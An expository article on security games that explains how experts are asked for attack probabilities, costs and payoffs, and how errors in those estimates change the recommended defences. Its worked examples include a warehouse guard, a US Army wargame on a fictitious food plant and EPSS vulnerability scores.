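# Expert estimates of attack probabilities and costs in security games: how they are obtained and how reliable they are

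## What a security game is and which numbers it needs

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or software controls to protect everything, and an attacker, who looks for what is left unprotected. Each chooses a strategy, and what each gains or loses depends on both choices. Researchers have built such models for airports, ports, wildlife parks and computer networks. Solving the model yields a recommended defence, such as how often the police should put a checkpoint on each road. The modeller first needs numbers for how likely an attack is to succeed, what it costs to mount, and what each side stands to gain or lose. Hardly anyone has measured these, so modellers usually ask experts.

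### One guard and two doors

Take a warehouse with a front door that leads to the valuable stock and a side door that leads to an office. The owner employs one guard, who can watch one door each night and always catches a burglar who tries that door. Each cell below shows the payoffs for one pair of strategies, which are each player's gains or losses after costs, in thousands of dollars.

| | Burglar tries the front | Burglar tries the side |
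|---|---|---|
| Guard at the front | owner 0, burglar −2 | owner −3, burglar +2 |
| Guard at the side | owner −10, burglar +6 | owner 0, burglar −2 |

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the guard always stands at the front, the burglar's best reply is the side door, and the owner loses 3. If the guard always stands at the side, the burglar uses the front door and the owner loses 10. The owner can lose less on average by randomising where the guard stands.

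Suppose the guard stands at the front with probability c, and the burglar has watched long enough to know c but cannot tell where the guard will be tonight. The front door is then worth 6 − 8c to the burglar on average, and the side door 4c − 2. These are equal when c is two thirds. Below that the burglar goes for the front, and the owner loses more than 3.3 on average. Just above it the burglar switches to the side door, and the average loss drops to about 2. So the guard should stand at the front very slightly more than two nights in three, at random. (A coin toss each night would cost the owner 5.)

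The two-thirds threshold depends only on the burglar's payoffs. The owner's losses, 10 and 3, determine only which side of it is better for the owner. To set the schedule well, the owner therefore has to know what a burglary is worth to the burglar, who is a stranger.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines a security game by a set of targets, each with four numbers: the defender's and the attacker's payoffs if the target is attacked while covered, and their payoffs if it is attacked while uncovered. The only restriction is that cover must help the defender and hurt the attacker. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with four targets and two guards, in which the targets are covered with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66. The attacker would gain 10 from attacking the last target if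 it were unguarded and lose 5 if it were guarded, so two-thirds coverage makes the attacker's average payoff zero. The other three probabilities do the same for their targets, so in this larger game too, the attacker's payoffs determine the coverage.

### Committing first

The burglar in the example studied the guard's habits before choosing a door. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a strategy first, usually a randomised one, and the attacker observes it before responding. In a simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's strategy in advance, and the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

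*Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, by An and Tambe, uses a small abstract game to show that going first can be an advantage. Each cell of the game's payoff table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

Row a gives the leader one point more than row b, whatever the follower does. If both players move at the same time, the leader therefore chooses a, the follower chooses c, and the leader gets 3. But if the leader commits to playing each row half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so the follower plays d and the leader averages 4.5.

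*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out the usual argument for why an attacker should believe in the commitment, which is that the defender acts day after day while the attacker watches, so the defender can build a reputation for a particular mix. The argument fails when the attacker cannot see the defence, as with undercover officers. This matters less in a large class of security games, for which Korzhyk and colleagues proved that any strategy that is optimal for a defender who commits first is also an equilibrium strategy in simultaneous play. The two-door example belongs to that class, so even a guard whom nobody had watched should stand at the front two nights in three.

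The order of play changes what each player must know. A burglar who has watched the guard doesn't need to know the owner's losses, but the owner needs to know the burglar's payoffs to predict how the burglar will respond. In models where the defender commits first, the defender must therefore do all the estimating, and much of the information needed is in the attacker's mind.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a commit-first model, ARMOR, to randomise road checkpoints since August 2007 and to schedule dog patrols since November 2007. The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related system, IRIS, in 2009, and the US Coast Guard adopted another, PROTECT. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, ARMOR's developers, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), guarantee that it makes the best use of a fixed number of officers, but only if the model's rewards are accurate.

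### The inputs, and what records can supply

Cyber security models often break an attack into layers that the attacker must pass in turn, such as a firewall, then a login, then the controls on the machine that matters. Colbert, Kott and Knachel (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming*, who developed their model alongside a US Army table-top exercise, write the average payoffs for one pair of strategies as

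attacker: b × P − A

defender: b × (1 − P) − D

Here A is what the attack costs the attacker, D is what the defence costs the defender, and b is the benefit of reaching the target. P is the total penetration probability, the chance of passing every layer, which comes from multiplying the chances for the single layers. Three layers that each let through half of all attacks give P = 0.125. (The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of passing that layer for an attacker who has already passed the ones before it.)

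Both formulas use the same b, so the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. Colbert and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and a modeller can drop the assumption. Without it, the model needs five inputs: penetration probabilities, defence costs, attack costs, the attacker's benefit and the defender's loss. If the model includes several types of attacker, it also needs the chance of facing each type, say 20% for a well-financed group and 80% for amateurs.

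The probability that an attack occurs is deliberately left off this list, because a security game uses the payoffs to predict where the attacker will strike. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) urged the department to consider such models in place of fixed attack probabilities, because an intelligent adversary responds to defences, so hardening one target changes the threat to the others.

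Defence costs are the easiest input to find in records, since the defender has the payroll and the invoices, but these records leave out some costs. Pita and colleagues point out that screening everything at the airport would take many more officers and also delay travellers. The delay would not appear in the airport's payroll or invoices.

Defenders who have already been attacked have a partial record of their losses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) reports that the casino company MGM Resorts lost over $100 million after intruders broke in in September 2023 and it refused to pay a ransom and shut down its own systems. A company that has had no such incident has to use a figure from one that has. Estimates also depend on which losses are counted. The National Research Council found that the department's estimates tended to cover only deaths, physical damage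 and first-order economic effects. Its models did not always include business interruption and psychological effects, which might be larger.

The casino break-ins show that the shared b can be a very poor estimate of the attacker's benefit. The second company, Caesars Entertainment, paid a ransom of about $15 million. MGM lost over $100 million but paid no ransom, so its loss did not measure the intruders' gain, whatever they made from stolen data. Some attackers are not after money. Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin who advised the Council's panel early in its work, told the Center for Public Integrity that official threat assessments tend to assume an enemy who wants to maximise deaths or damage, when the enemy may be content with heavy media coverage. In the airport case, Pita and colleagues allow that an attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch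 him. A defender's records don't show what that publicity is worth to the attacker, and the cost of mounting the attack is just as hard to see from outside.

A penetration probability can be estimated by dividing successful attacks by attempted ones, if there are enough attacks to count. Poachers and petty thieves strike repeatedly, and An and Tambe describe defenders who use the resulting data to update their strategies. Attacks on airports or ports are rare, and the National Research Council concluded that historical data will rarely support statistically valid estimates of how often terrorists attack or how often they succeed.

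Breach probabilities are hard to estimate partly because attacks are rare. A site that has stopped all twenty attempts against it could still have a true breach probability of nearly 14%, since at that rate twenty attempts in a row would all fail about one time in twenty. Natural hazards pose the same problem, and the Council notes that 50 to 100 years of river measurements are not enough to pin down a 1,000-year flood. Unlike floods, attacks can also go unnoticed. Undetected breaches are left out of the count of successes, and unnoticed failures are left out of the count of attempts, so the recorded success rate can be too low or too high. Attackers also learn and defences change, so last year's success rate may no longer apply.

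Staged attacks avoid some of these problems. The Council accepts that exercises with real players can yield a rough success rate, but warns that they are often specific to one scenario. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges that the developers of the counter-terrorism systems could not run controlled field experiments against real adversaries.

Many published games use made-up numbers. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) sets its transition probabilities at values such as 0.7 and 0.4, which are adequate for testing an algorithm but don't help anyone defend a network. Hossain and Calboreanu criticize earlier cyber games for assigning payoffs arbitrarily. They instead take an exploitability score of 2.87 from a standard system for rating software flaws, divide it by the maximum of 3.887, and use the result, 0.739, as the attacker's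 chance of success. This ties the number to a published standard but doesn't make it a probability, because the score rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, and dividing it by its maximum doesn't show whether 74 of 100 such attacks succeed.

### What an expert's probability means

When records are insufficient, the model uses a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a particular person believes that something will happen. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. One traditional way to define it is through betting. An expert who puts the chance of a breach at 0.2 should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the breach happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that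 a bet cannot reveal a belief about an event that nobody can verify, which is nearly the case for undetected intrusions.

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. It can still be criticized, and people who call expert numbers "unreliable" may mean any of three different faults.

Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen, so an expert who gives each of 100 attacks a 20% chance of success, and then sees 45 succeed, is badly calibrated. The same test applies to ranges. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave intervals that they were 95% sure contained the true value, but in some studies as few as 65% of the intervals did. He cautions that researchers may unconsciously pick quantities with surprising values, which could explain part of the apparent overconfidence. Well-calibrated estimates can still be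 too general to be useful. If 30% of all attacks succeed, an expert who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the warehouse owner which door is weaker.

An expert's probabilities are incoherent if together they break the rules of probability. An expert who gives an attacker a 0.3 chance of passing the firewall and a 0.4 chance of passing both the firewall and the login is incoherent, because passing both can't be more likely than passing the firewall. An analyst can catch this without waiting for an attack. Such errors are easy to make because the wording of a question affects the answer. O'Hagan asked one group of course participants for the probability that China would win fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics, and the average answer was 0.077. A second group saw the same range split in two, and their two answers added up to 0.104 on average. The sample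 was small and the groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a model would have received a different number depending on which version of the question was used. Coherence proves little about accuracy, since probabilities of 0.9 for a breach and 0.1 for no breach are coherent but may be very wrong.

Two experts can disagree, as when one puts the chance of a breach at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, and a single expert can be inconsistent, answering 0.2 in March and 0.5 in June. Disagreement between people need not mean that either has made a mistake. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, notes that people with different knowledge and experience have different uncertainty. A defender still has to choose one schedule, and the experts' differences can affect that choice. In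 *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) invented two experts who ranked ten US urban areas by their appeal to terrorists. One placed Houston last and the other placed it fourth, and the two rankings led to different divisions of the defence budget. The single expert's change between March and June is harder to justify. If the expert learned nothing relevant in between, the difference of 0.3 is noise, and the defence would depend on when the expert was asked.

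## How errors in expert numbers change a game's recommendation

If an expert's estimate changes from 0.2 to 0.5 in three months, the game's recommendation may reverse or stay the same, depending on the other numbers in the payoff table. A wargame that the US Army Research Laboratory ran on an imaginary food factory has examples of both.

### The food factory

The laboratory studies industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. Colbert, Sullivan and Kott (2017), in *Cyber-Physical War Gaming*, explain that security experiments on these systems are difficult or impossible because the systems are in operational use. The laboratory therefore also holds table-top sessions. In the session that Colbert and colleagues analysed, a red team planned attacks on AQUA, a fictitious packaged-meal plant, and a blue team planned its defence. The teams first worked separately, then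 met and shared their plans.

The red team proposed five attacks:

1. crack the password of the plant's wireless network
2. coerce an employee into installing a rogue device or malware
3. get an accomplice hired at the plant
4. infect the machine that prepares software patches
5. get an infected USB device, such as a mouse, plugged in

The blue team listed 15 mitigations and their costs, which ranged from $4k for reconfiguring the network to $40k for an intrusion detection system. These could be combined in 32,768 ways, so the analysis covered only four packages, plus "no action" for reference. Defence 1 costs $65k and consists of five basic measures, including better wireless security, staff training and a ban on installing from USB media. Defence 4 costs $264k and includes 14 of the 15 mitigations.

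The red team estimated what each attack would cost and how far each mitigation would reduce its chance of success. It gave some costs in dollars and others in hours, which were converted to dollars at $1,000 an hour. The payoffs follow from these estimates and the formulas in the previous section, where b is the benefit of reaching the target and P is the chance of passing every layer.

For example, attack 2 against defence 1 has P = 0.5 and costs the attacker $69k. With b at $1,000k, the attacker's payoff is 500 − 69 = 431 and the defender's is 500 − 65 = 435. The table gives both payoffs for every pair, the attacker's first, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

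| | No action ($0) | Defence 1 ($65k) | Defence 2 ($144k) | Defence 3 ($182k) | Defence 4 ($264k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 (wireless) | 756, 0 | 428, 235 | 358, 226 | 358, 188 | −193, 657 |
| Attack 2 (employee) | 935, 0 | 431, 435 | 11, 776 | −49, 798 | −68, 735 |
| Attack 3 (accomplice) | 680, 0 | −324, 935 | −324, 856 | −324, 818 | −344, 736 |
| Attack 4 (patches) | 465, 500 | 86, 810 | 74, 744 | 74, 706 | 74, 624 |
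| Attack 5 (USB device) | 460, 500 | 210, 685 | 210, 606 | 210, 568 | 210, 486 |
| Attacker's best reply | attack 2 | attack 2 | attack 1 | attack 1 | attack 5 |
| Defender then gets | 0 | 435 | 226 | 188 | 486 |

Colbert and colleagues found no pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. They discuss several other ways to choose, some of which favour defence 4 and some defence 1. The last two rows of the table show the results of the commit-first rule instead, with the defender installing one package. Randomising is left out because a plant can't swap its firewalls every night as the warehouse owner can move a guard. Under the commit-first rule, defence 4 is best, with 486 against 435 for defence 1.

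The paper's text gives b as $100k, but its payoff tables are consistent only with $1,000k, so the calculations here use that figure. If b were $100k, defence 4 would cost more than twice what it protects, and every attack on a plant with defence 1 would lose the attacker money.

Colbert and colleagues suspect that collecting the inputs is the hardest step of the method. They warn that experts' numbers may be difficult and expensive to obtain and may still be subjective, inconsistent or unreliable.

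### Changing the inputs

The paper does not test how much such faults would matter. The results below come from a separate calculation that puts altered inputs through the paper's formulas.

Attack 5 is the attacker's best reply to defence 4. The red team gave it a 0.5 chance of working before any mitigation, and judged that safeguarding the plant's documents would multiply that chance by 0.5, reducing it to 0.25. If both estimates had been 0.55, the reduced chance would be 0.3025 and defence 4 would yield 433.5. Defence 1 would still yield 435, because the attacker's best reply to it would still be attack 2. The recommendation would therefore switch from defence 4, which costs $264k, to defence 1, which costs $65k. Because the plant does not exist, it is hard to see how anyone could justify choosing 0.50 over 0.55 for these estimates.

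The results are even more sensitive to the labour rate. Against defence 1, attack 1 takes 272 hours of work, while attack 2 takes four hours plus $65k for research and a bribe. At $1,000 an hour, attack 2 is better for the attacker, with a payoff of 431 compared with 428 for attack 1. At $988 an hour, a cut of 1.2%, attack 1 is better. The attacker gains almost nothing by switching, but attack 1 succeeds 70% of the time and attack 2 only 50%, so the defender's payoff from defence 1 drops from 435 to 235.

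Together, the two changes can lead the blue team to choose the wrong defence. If it revised its probabilities to 0.55, it would install defence 1 and expect 435. If the attacker's labour actually cost $988 an hour, the team would get only 235, while defence 4 would have brought in 433.5. The team's regret, meaning its loss compared with the best decision under the true numbers, would be 198.5. An error of $12 an hour in the attacker's estimated wage would therefore cost the plant nearly $200,000.

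Underestimating the rate can't cause that loss, but a large underestimate causes a different one. If the true rate is above about $1,540 an hour, attack 1 is too expensive to use against defence 2, so the attacker switches to attack 5 and defence 2 yields 606. That is 120 more than defence 4 yields, and defence 2 costs $120k less.

The benefit b has the oddest effect, because a more valuable plant sometimes justifies less protection. Defence 1 is best with b at $300k, defence 2 at $500k, defence 1 again at $700k, and defence 4 at $1,000k. This happens because a higher b also makes expensive attacks worthwhile. Somewhere above $600k, the wireless attack begins to pay against defence 2, which is weak against it, and defence 2 loses its advantage. A defender who knows only that b is "probably on the low side" can't tell which way to adjust the defence.

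### Near-ties

Moving the probabilities to 0.55 changed the recommended defence, but a blue team that kept defence 4 anyway would have lost only $1,500. The payoff from each defence changes smoothly with the probabilities, so two defences are worth nearly the same at the point where the recommendation switches between them. The two defences here still differ by $199,000 in upfront cost, which may matter to whoever holds the budget. The loss from keeping the wrong defence grows with the error, and if both probabilities should have been 0.6, keeping defence 4 would cost $59,000.

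The change in the labour rate made two attacks almost equally attractive to the attacker. At a near-tie like this, the defender's payoff jumps when the attacker switches from one attack to the other, because attacks that are worth the same to the attacker can do very different amounts of damage to the defender.

Solving a security game tends to create near-ties of this sort. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) explain why in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*. If one target were clearly the most attractive, the defender could move some protection to it from targets that had more than they needed. A defender who keeps making such improvements ends up with several targets that attract the attacker equally. The owner in the two-door example created a near-tie by putting the guard at the front door very slightly more than two nights in three. If the burglar's gain from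 an unguarded front door were $6,100 instead of $6,000, the burglar would choose the front under that schedule, and the owner's average loss would rise from about $2,000 to $3,300.

Game theorists usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between options will choose the one that is best for the defender. They argue that the defender can always make the attacker prefer that option by adding a tiny amount of protection in the right place. This works if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs to within the size of that change, which is unlikely when an expert has estimated them to one decimal place. Mutzari and colleagues, whose models have several defenders, add that the attacker's view of the defences may also be noisy.

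Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, measured the effect of the assumption. They modelled a network of 16 machines with real software flaws, where the defender places decoys and the attacker picks a machine. With one version of the standard severity scores, the best defence left five machines exactly tied as targets, and its calculated value to the defender was −76.92. Against simulated attackers who choose with a little randomness, and so split their attacks among the tied machines, it was worth about half a point less. With an older version of the scores, nine machines tied, and the defender's payoffs across them ran from −63.1 to −91.7. The calculation had credited the defender with −63.1, the best of these payoffs, but the simulated result was near −80. The gap was much larger with the older scores because the tied attacks differed so much in the harm they did.

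### Long products and harmless errors

Because penetration probabilities are products, errors in the factors compound. Two judgements that are each 10% too low make the product 19% too low, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. With eight such judgements, the product is less than half of what it should be. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but a team that underrates attackers tends to underrate them at every layer.

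A large relative error in an estimate can leave the recommendation unchanged. The estimated chance that attack 2 succeeds against defence 4 is the product of eight judgements and comes to 0.00125. If all eight were 10% too low, the true chance would be about 0.003, and the attack would still lose money. The published calculation also departs from the red team's list, in which decoy machines multiply the attacker's chance by 0.7 and waste 20 hours of the attacker's time. The calculation uses 0.5 and leaves out the hours. Correcting both lowers the attacker's payoff from −68 to −87, compared with 210 for attack 5.

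A product can also be wrong when each of its factors is right. Defence 4 includes a sensor feed that, in the red team's judgement, halves the chance of attack 1 at each of three layers, for a combined factor of 0.125. But an intruder who knows how to evade the sensor at one layer may well evade it at the next two. In the extreme case, the sensor either catches the intruder at the first layer or never does, so the combined factor is 0.5 and P for attack 1 rises from 0.08 to 0.315. The estimate therefore depends on how analysts split an attack into stages. Even this fourfold error would not change the recommendation, because attack 1 would give the attacker only 43 against defence 4, and the attacker would still choose attack 5.

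Some inputs could be very wrong without changing the recommendation. The red team judged that the ban on USB installs defeats attack 3 completely, and a probability of exactly zero is suspect. But even if the ban did nothing, attack 3 would earn the attacker 376 against defence 1, still less than attack 2, and would lose money against defence 4. Defence 4 therefore remains the best choice for any probability between 0 and 1.

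Dominance gives the most protection against bad numbers. One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defence 1 dominates "no action" by at least 185 against each of the five attacks, so the defender can be confident about installing something, even with poor estimates of which attack is coming. Neither defence 1 nor defence 4 has such a margin over the other, so the choice between them is less certain.

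### Ten thousand versions of one game

An analyst who changes inputs by hand finds only the sensitive ones they think to test. In *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) changed inputs at random instead. In their example, an organisation chooses among ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9. Level 0 costs €0.05 million, and each further level adds another €0.05 million. A hacker sees the level and decides whether to attack. A successful attack destroys the whole business, worth €7 million. The probability that an attack succeeds falls from 0.5 at level 0 to 0.10 at level 7, 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. The hacker nets €1.97 million from a success and loses €0.53 million on a failure.

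With the original inputs, the hacker attacks at levels 0 to 7 and does not attack at levels 8 and 9. Level 8 is the best choice because it is the cheapest level that deters the hacker.

Ekin and colleagues then drew 10,000 variations of the hacker's success probabilities and appetite for risk, and solved the game again for each. Level 8 was best in only 25% of them, level 9 in 42% and level 7 in 16%. In about a third of cases, the organisation's optimal expected utility (its payoff after allowing for its dislike of risk) varied widely. The largest regret was 42.5% of the optimum.

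They describe the changes as small. That is fair for the probabilities, since the one for level 8 typically moved by less than one percentage point. The appetite for risk had much more room. It enters through a coefficient e, and the hacker attacks when

p × exp(1.97e) + (1 − p) × exp(−0.53e) > 1

where p is the chance of success. An e near zero describes a hacker who cares only about the average gain, and a larger e describes one who is drawn to a big win. The original game sets e at 1, and the test drew it from anywhere between 0 and 2. Solving the inequality with the original probabilities shows that level 8 is the cheapest deterrent only when e lies between about 0.66 and 1.15. That band covers a quarter of the range, which matches the 25% that Ekin and colleagues found. Above 1.15 the hacker attacks at level 8 too, and this accounts for the 42% of cases in which level 9 was best. Nearly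 all the instability comes from a single number that describes a stranger's temperament.

The possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the organisation buys level 9 when level 8 would have deterred the hacker, it wastes €0.05 million. If it buys level 8 and the hacker attacks anyway, its expected cost rises from €0.45 million to €0.80 million. When Ekin and colleagues included the organisation's uncertainty in the model, level 9 was the best choice.

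### Misreading a correct probability

So far the expert's number has been wrong and everyone has used it correctly. The reverse also happens. Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula for this, now known as Prelec's probability weighting function:

w(p) = exp[−(−log p)^α]

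Here p is the true probability, w(p) is the probability as the person perceives it, and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the person perceives probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. With α = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like 8% and a 90% chance like 77%. The distortion compounds when someone applies the function to each step of an attack and multiplies the results. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give the attacker a 66% chance overall, but it feels like 35% to this person.

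*BASCPS* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020) studied how this affects a security budget. It represents a network as an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take to move from one machine to the next. In one example, the attacker must take a shared first step, then either of two separate two-step routes, then a shared last step. If the defender spends x on a step, the attacker succeeds at it with probability exp(−x), so a step with no spending always succeeds.

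Suppose the budget is 3. An unbiased defender spends all of it on the shared steps, which protects both routes, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 5%. A defender with α = 0.5 spends 1 on each shared step and 0.25 on each of the four others. Each route then has only 2.5 units of protection, and the attacker's chance is 8.2%. This happens because Prelec's curve is very steep near certainty. Spending 0.25 on an undefended step cuts its true probability from 1 to 0.78, but the biased defender perceives a drop to 0.61 and so overestimates the benefit. A companion paper, *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020), shows that a network's unbiased defenders can benefit from having biased ones alongside them.

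BASCPS also reports an experiment in which 145 students at Purdue University distributed 24 units of defence over a similar network ten times, with real money for a successful defence. Only 27% of the allocations matched the unbiased solution, which puts everything on the one step that every route shares. On a second network, which included a link that no value of α would justify defending, only 29% left that link undefended. The paper attributes this to a separate habit of spreading resources over whatever options are available. Despite feedback, more than a quarter of the students got worse over the ten rounds on the first network, while about a third improved. Security professionals may well do better, as the paper predicts, but it did not test any.

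In a simulated electricity system with two defenders, the harm from misreading probabilities depended on the budget. With α = 0.6, total losses were 1% higher than for unbiased defenders when the budget was very small, 12% higher at five times that budget and 28% higher at ten times. At twenty times, the difference almost disappeared. Misreading probabilities made little difference at the smallest budget because the defenders would have had heavy losses however they spent it, and at the largest because they had enough money to waste some.

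Finally, BASCPS added random noise to the starting probability of each step in the electricity system, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3, which is enough to turn a 0.6 into a 0.3 or a 0.9 fairly often. The noise affected unbiased defenders' losses much less than those of moderately and highly biased defenders. Unbiased defenders had put most of their money on steps that the attacker could not avoid. In the six-step example, where money works equally well on every step, a unit spent on a shared step protects both routes, while a unit spent on a branch protects only one. The shared step is therefore at least as good a place for the money whatever the starting probabilities are, so the defender doesn't need an expert to estimate which route the attacker is more likely to get through.

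## How experts are asked for the probability of a breach

When the best defence depends on an attacker's chance of getting through, and that chance can't be estimated from records, analysts have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning what experts know into numbers with stated uncertainty, and much of the work comes before the experts give any numbers.

### Defining the event

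A usable question specifies the attacker, the company and the length of time, because experts asked only "How likely is a breach?" will each imagine different ones. It also describes the event so exactly that two investigators with full access to the company's systems would later agree on whether it had happened.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the type of attack. Published lists of each gave them 560 combinations, and they dropped the rare and implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. They want to estimate how much AI helps attackers, but they begin with baseline scenarios in which AI plays no significant part. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), sets out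 one of these scenarios in full.

| Detail | How the scenario settles it |
|---|---|
| Attacker | a ransomware crew of about ten people with about $1 million |
| Target | a company with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million |
| Method | exploiting a flaw in an application or device that faces the internet |
| Defences | security fundamentals, generally done well |
| Start of an attempt | the first try at exploiting a flaw, after any scanning |
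| Success | the crew encrypts the company's systems and steals confidential files |

The expert then estimates the chance that such a crew, when it first tries to exploit a flaw at such a company, will both carry out the encryption and get the files. Crews and companies that fit the description still differ, so the estimate is an average over all such attempts. The scenario sets no deadline for a single attack. This matters little for ransomware, since by 2023 intruders typically struck within a day of getting in, but a question about espionage would need a deadline.

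The estimated probability of success can change by a factor of thousands depending on when an attempt is considered to start. According to one published count, there were 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculate that each criminal would then make about 160,000 attempts a year and succeed only a handful of times, a success rate of perhaps one in 40,000. Counting only from the first exploit, they put the success rate at about one in ten, which could describe the same criminals.

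The probability also depends on what counts as success. Only about 30% of victims pay, so if success means getting money, the chance falls from 10% to about 3%. An analyst can use either figure in a security game, but the attacker's benefit has to match it. With the 10% figure, the benefit must be an average over all victims, including those who pay nothing.

A game also needs a probability for each pair of attack and defence, so every question must specify which defences are in place. The food factory's red team avoided some of this work by estimating how much each mitigation would reduce an attack's chance of success.

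### Starting from recorded frequencies

Before making a judgement, the expert should look up how often similar events have happened, then adjust this base rate for whatever is different about the current case. However, published frequencies often describe a slightly different event.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model published by FIRST, an association of security teams. It gives every listed software flaw a new score between 0 and 1 each day, which FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the probability of observing any attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The model uses facts such as the flaw's age, its vendor and whether exploit code is public. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month, far more than any expert could follow. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing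 EPSS v4*, the first version had only 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, and the second had over 1,000. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for June 2026, with a 23% improvement over the fourth.

An EPSS score is meant as a real probability, unlike the exploitability score that Hossain and Calboreanu divided by its maximum. It is the probability that someone, anywhere, will try to exploit a vulnerability, not that the attempt will succeed or that it will happen at a particular company. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) adds that the score takes no account of an organisation's own controls or the damage an exploit would do, and that FIRST does not share the underlying data or model.

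EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, which a security game derives from the payoffs. Even an accurate EPSS score is therefore the wrong number to enter as a penetration probability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds once attempted.

In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) multiply the EPSS score by the chance that an exploit gets past the organisation's own controls. If the score is 0.10 and the controls stop 60% of exploits, the result is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. The 0.40 is the input to the game, and Shaffer and Voicu have to survey experts or run tests to get it.

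The 30-day period needs care as well. A 10% chance over 30 days can't simply be multiplied up to a year, since that would give more than 100%. If the risk is the same every day, the chance over T days is

1 − (1 − P)^(T/30)

which gives 72% for a year. However, attackers tend to lose interest in a flaw as it ages. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a declining risk to 1,362 entries in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. With their fitted curve, the one-year figure for a newly disclosed flaw is only about 38%. Older studies can cause a similar mix-up, because the EPSS model of 2021 predicted exploitation over the first 12 months after disclosure, as *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) points out.

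Critics have also questioned the forecasts themselves. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies which found that serious flaws often had a low EPSS score, or none, when they entered the government catalogue. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accurate low scores would still leave many exploited flaws. If each of the more than 48,000 flaws new in 2025 had a 1% chance of exploitation in a given month, attackers would exploit about 480 of them that month, all with low scores. *Ties at the Top* (2026) also notes that the listing date does not show when exploitation began. FIRST itself advises using direct evidence of exploitation, where it exists, instead of the score.

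An organisation can also use its own logs to estimate the chance of getting past its controls, but the logs omit attempts that nobody noticed. In Shaffer and Voicu's example, a control that detects only 70% of exploit attempts would seem from its logs to stop nearly all of them. Automated attack simulations help, but they use known techniques, so they overstate how well the control would work against a new technique.

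Sometimes the base rate depends on the judgement it should inform. Murray and colleagues wanted to know how many attacks a ransomware crew attempts each year, but the records mostly cover successes, at three or four per person. They therefore divided by their own estimate that 10% of attempts succeed, which gave about 350 attempts a year for a crew of ten. That number can't be used to check the 10%. (They settled on 200, giving more weight to an estimate of how much work ten people can do.)

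The same statistic can also support very different estimates. Murray and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that attackers would succeed in running their own code on the victim's machines, based partly on a report that 6% of one security firm's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. To test an expert reviewer, they then replaced this estimate with a false one of 85% and cited the same 6%, arguing that so few alerts meant scripts were hard to spot. The reviewer called the false estimate "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He also objected to the other two false values in the set. This is mildly encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he had been told that some values might be false.

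### Splitting the attack into stages

An expert may find it easier to judge each stage of an attack than the whole. The total penetration probability is then the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones, as with layers of defence.

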